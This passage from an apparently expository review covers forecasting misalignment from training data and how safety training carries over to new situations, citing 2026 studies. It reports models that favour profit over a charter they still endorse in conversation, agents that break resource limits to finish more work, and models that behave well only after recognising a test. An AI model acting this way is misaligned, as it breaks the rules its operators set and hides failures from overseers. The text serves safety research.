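- how coherently the new data push towards it, as judged by a language model that reads the data
- the strongest such push towards any type of misbehaviour
- how often the assessed model already misbehaves in that way

None of these requires fine-tuning the assessed model. The forecaster had an AUROC of 0.801, versus at most 0.653 for leading language models asked directly for a forecast. Its average squared error was 0.134. About 22% of the test combinations were failures, so always forecasting 22% would have given an error of about 0.17.

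The forecaster relied mostly on the strongest push towards any type of misbehaviour, not on whether the data matched the particular type. This fits the results on insecure code, where the general character of the answers mattered more than their subject. The assessed model's own rate of misbehaviour, a model-relative measure, did worse than chance when used alone (AUROC 0.410).

Even this forecast is about visible failures, which Chen and colleagues measured with multiple-choice questions. They discarded any question on which one of three advanced models chose the misaligned answer more than 20% of the time, taking this as evidence that the question was ambiguous. This rule is sensible quality control, but if that model really had the fault, it would also discard the question that revealed it.

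Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from ordinary training data, which often reduced misalignment on the multiple-choice questions. The results were less clear in open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1. Misalignment rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on all of it, but the error bars overlapped.

### How far safety training carries over

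Several 2026 studies measure how well good behaviour persists as situations become less like the training data. They set their distance scales in different ways, and none defines distance by where models fail.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used rules as their distance scale. They wrote a seven-clause charter for an AI that sends out trading ships. The models first read many documents about the whole charter, then trained on examples of five clauses. Every model followed those five. Reading about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The scale has only two levels, clauses with examples and clauses without, so it can't show whether compliance falls gradually with distance, but the researchers fixed it before testing.

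Another of their experiments shows how easily people could miss a failure. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced that rate to 13%. Yet in ordinary conversation both versions knew the charter and endorsed it at about the same rate. Any distance based on the average training example would have changed little, and a developer who only talked to the models would have seen no failure for a distance to predict.

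Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built the environments in which agents work so that violations could be observed. For example, an agent might be allowed only a limited number of requests to an outside service. The software records every action, so it can detect a violation even when breaking the rule lets the agent complete more real work. The distance scale depends on what the designer changes, which may be the details of a task, its wording, the scope of permission or the mechanism behind the rule.

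Shen trained a model with 4 billion parameters on tasks with resource limits, penalising any violation. On 32 new tasks in which evidence and approval requirements changed during the task, it completed 89.1% of its attempts safely, compared with 53.1% for a model trained without the penalty. Both models completed all the work, so a score based only on output would have rated them equal. The result is good evidence that safe behaviour can carry over to a new kind of rule, but the experiment used only rules that the designer knew how to check.

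*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) defines distance by how common each category of harmful request is in the training data. A category counts as under-represented if it makes up less than 5% of training prompts. A new training method reduced the rate of harmful responses from 29.7% to 7.5% in these categories, and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the better-represented ones. The first reduction is larger in percentage points, but both rates fell by about three-quarters. The under-represented categories still have the higher rate of harmful responses, as the distance would predict.

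The same study trained a classifier to tell test prompts from training prompts. It separated them almost perfectly for all three benchmarks, with AUROCs between 0.964 and 0.998. This confirms that the benchmarks differ from the training data, but the scores are all so close to the maximum that they are little help in predicting which benchmark will cause more failures.

### The case for stand-in shifts and the case against

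The main argument for stand-in shifts is that developers have to decide whether to trust a system, and tests on visible failures are better evidence than none. These tests are particularly useful for ruling methods out. If a distance can't predict failures on university mathematics or in Shen's workflows, people have little reason to trust it where nobody can check the answers. Researchers could also make the stand-ins more realistic by choosing questions that only experts can judge, letting non-experts build the forecast, and then asking the experts how accurate it was. Chen and colleagues do something similar when they forecast the behaviour of stronger models from weaker ones.

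Critics can accept all this and still deny that success on the stand-ins supports the last step. Wind tunnel tests are informative because engineers understand how air flow in the tunnel relates to air flow in flight, and they can compare their predictions with real flights. Nobody has a comparable theory for reward models, and nobody can check predictions about how those models handle answers that people can't judge. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, which is that a model could do well on every GENIES task by imitating human judgement, so a method that works there may not work on tasks beyond human ability.

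A distance that predicts where a model will lose skill could underestimate how soon it will stop being safe. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares models that learned from a teacher who performs tasks safely with models whose teacher ignores safety. Both learned the training tasks about equally well, but safe behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new tasks. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model that behaves well in chat may not do so as an agent with tools, and that it is unclear how large the difference generally is.

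The disagreement depends largely on whether visible and hidden failures have the same cause. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tests whether a remedy generalises by changing the scenario, subject or format, but it explicitly requires the mechanism of the failure to stay the same, because a remedy for one mechanism need not work on another. Researchers can meet that condition for a failure they have already studied. But if a model gives wrong answers that nobody can recognise as wrong, or behaves well only because it has recognised a test, researchers may not know the mechanism, so they can't tell which visible failures could stand in for the hidden one.
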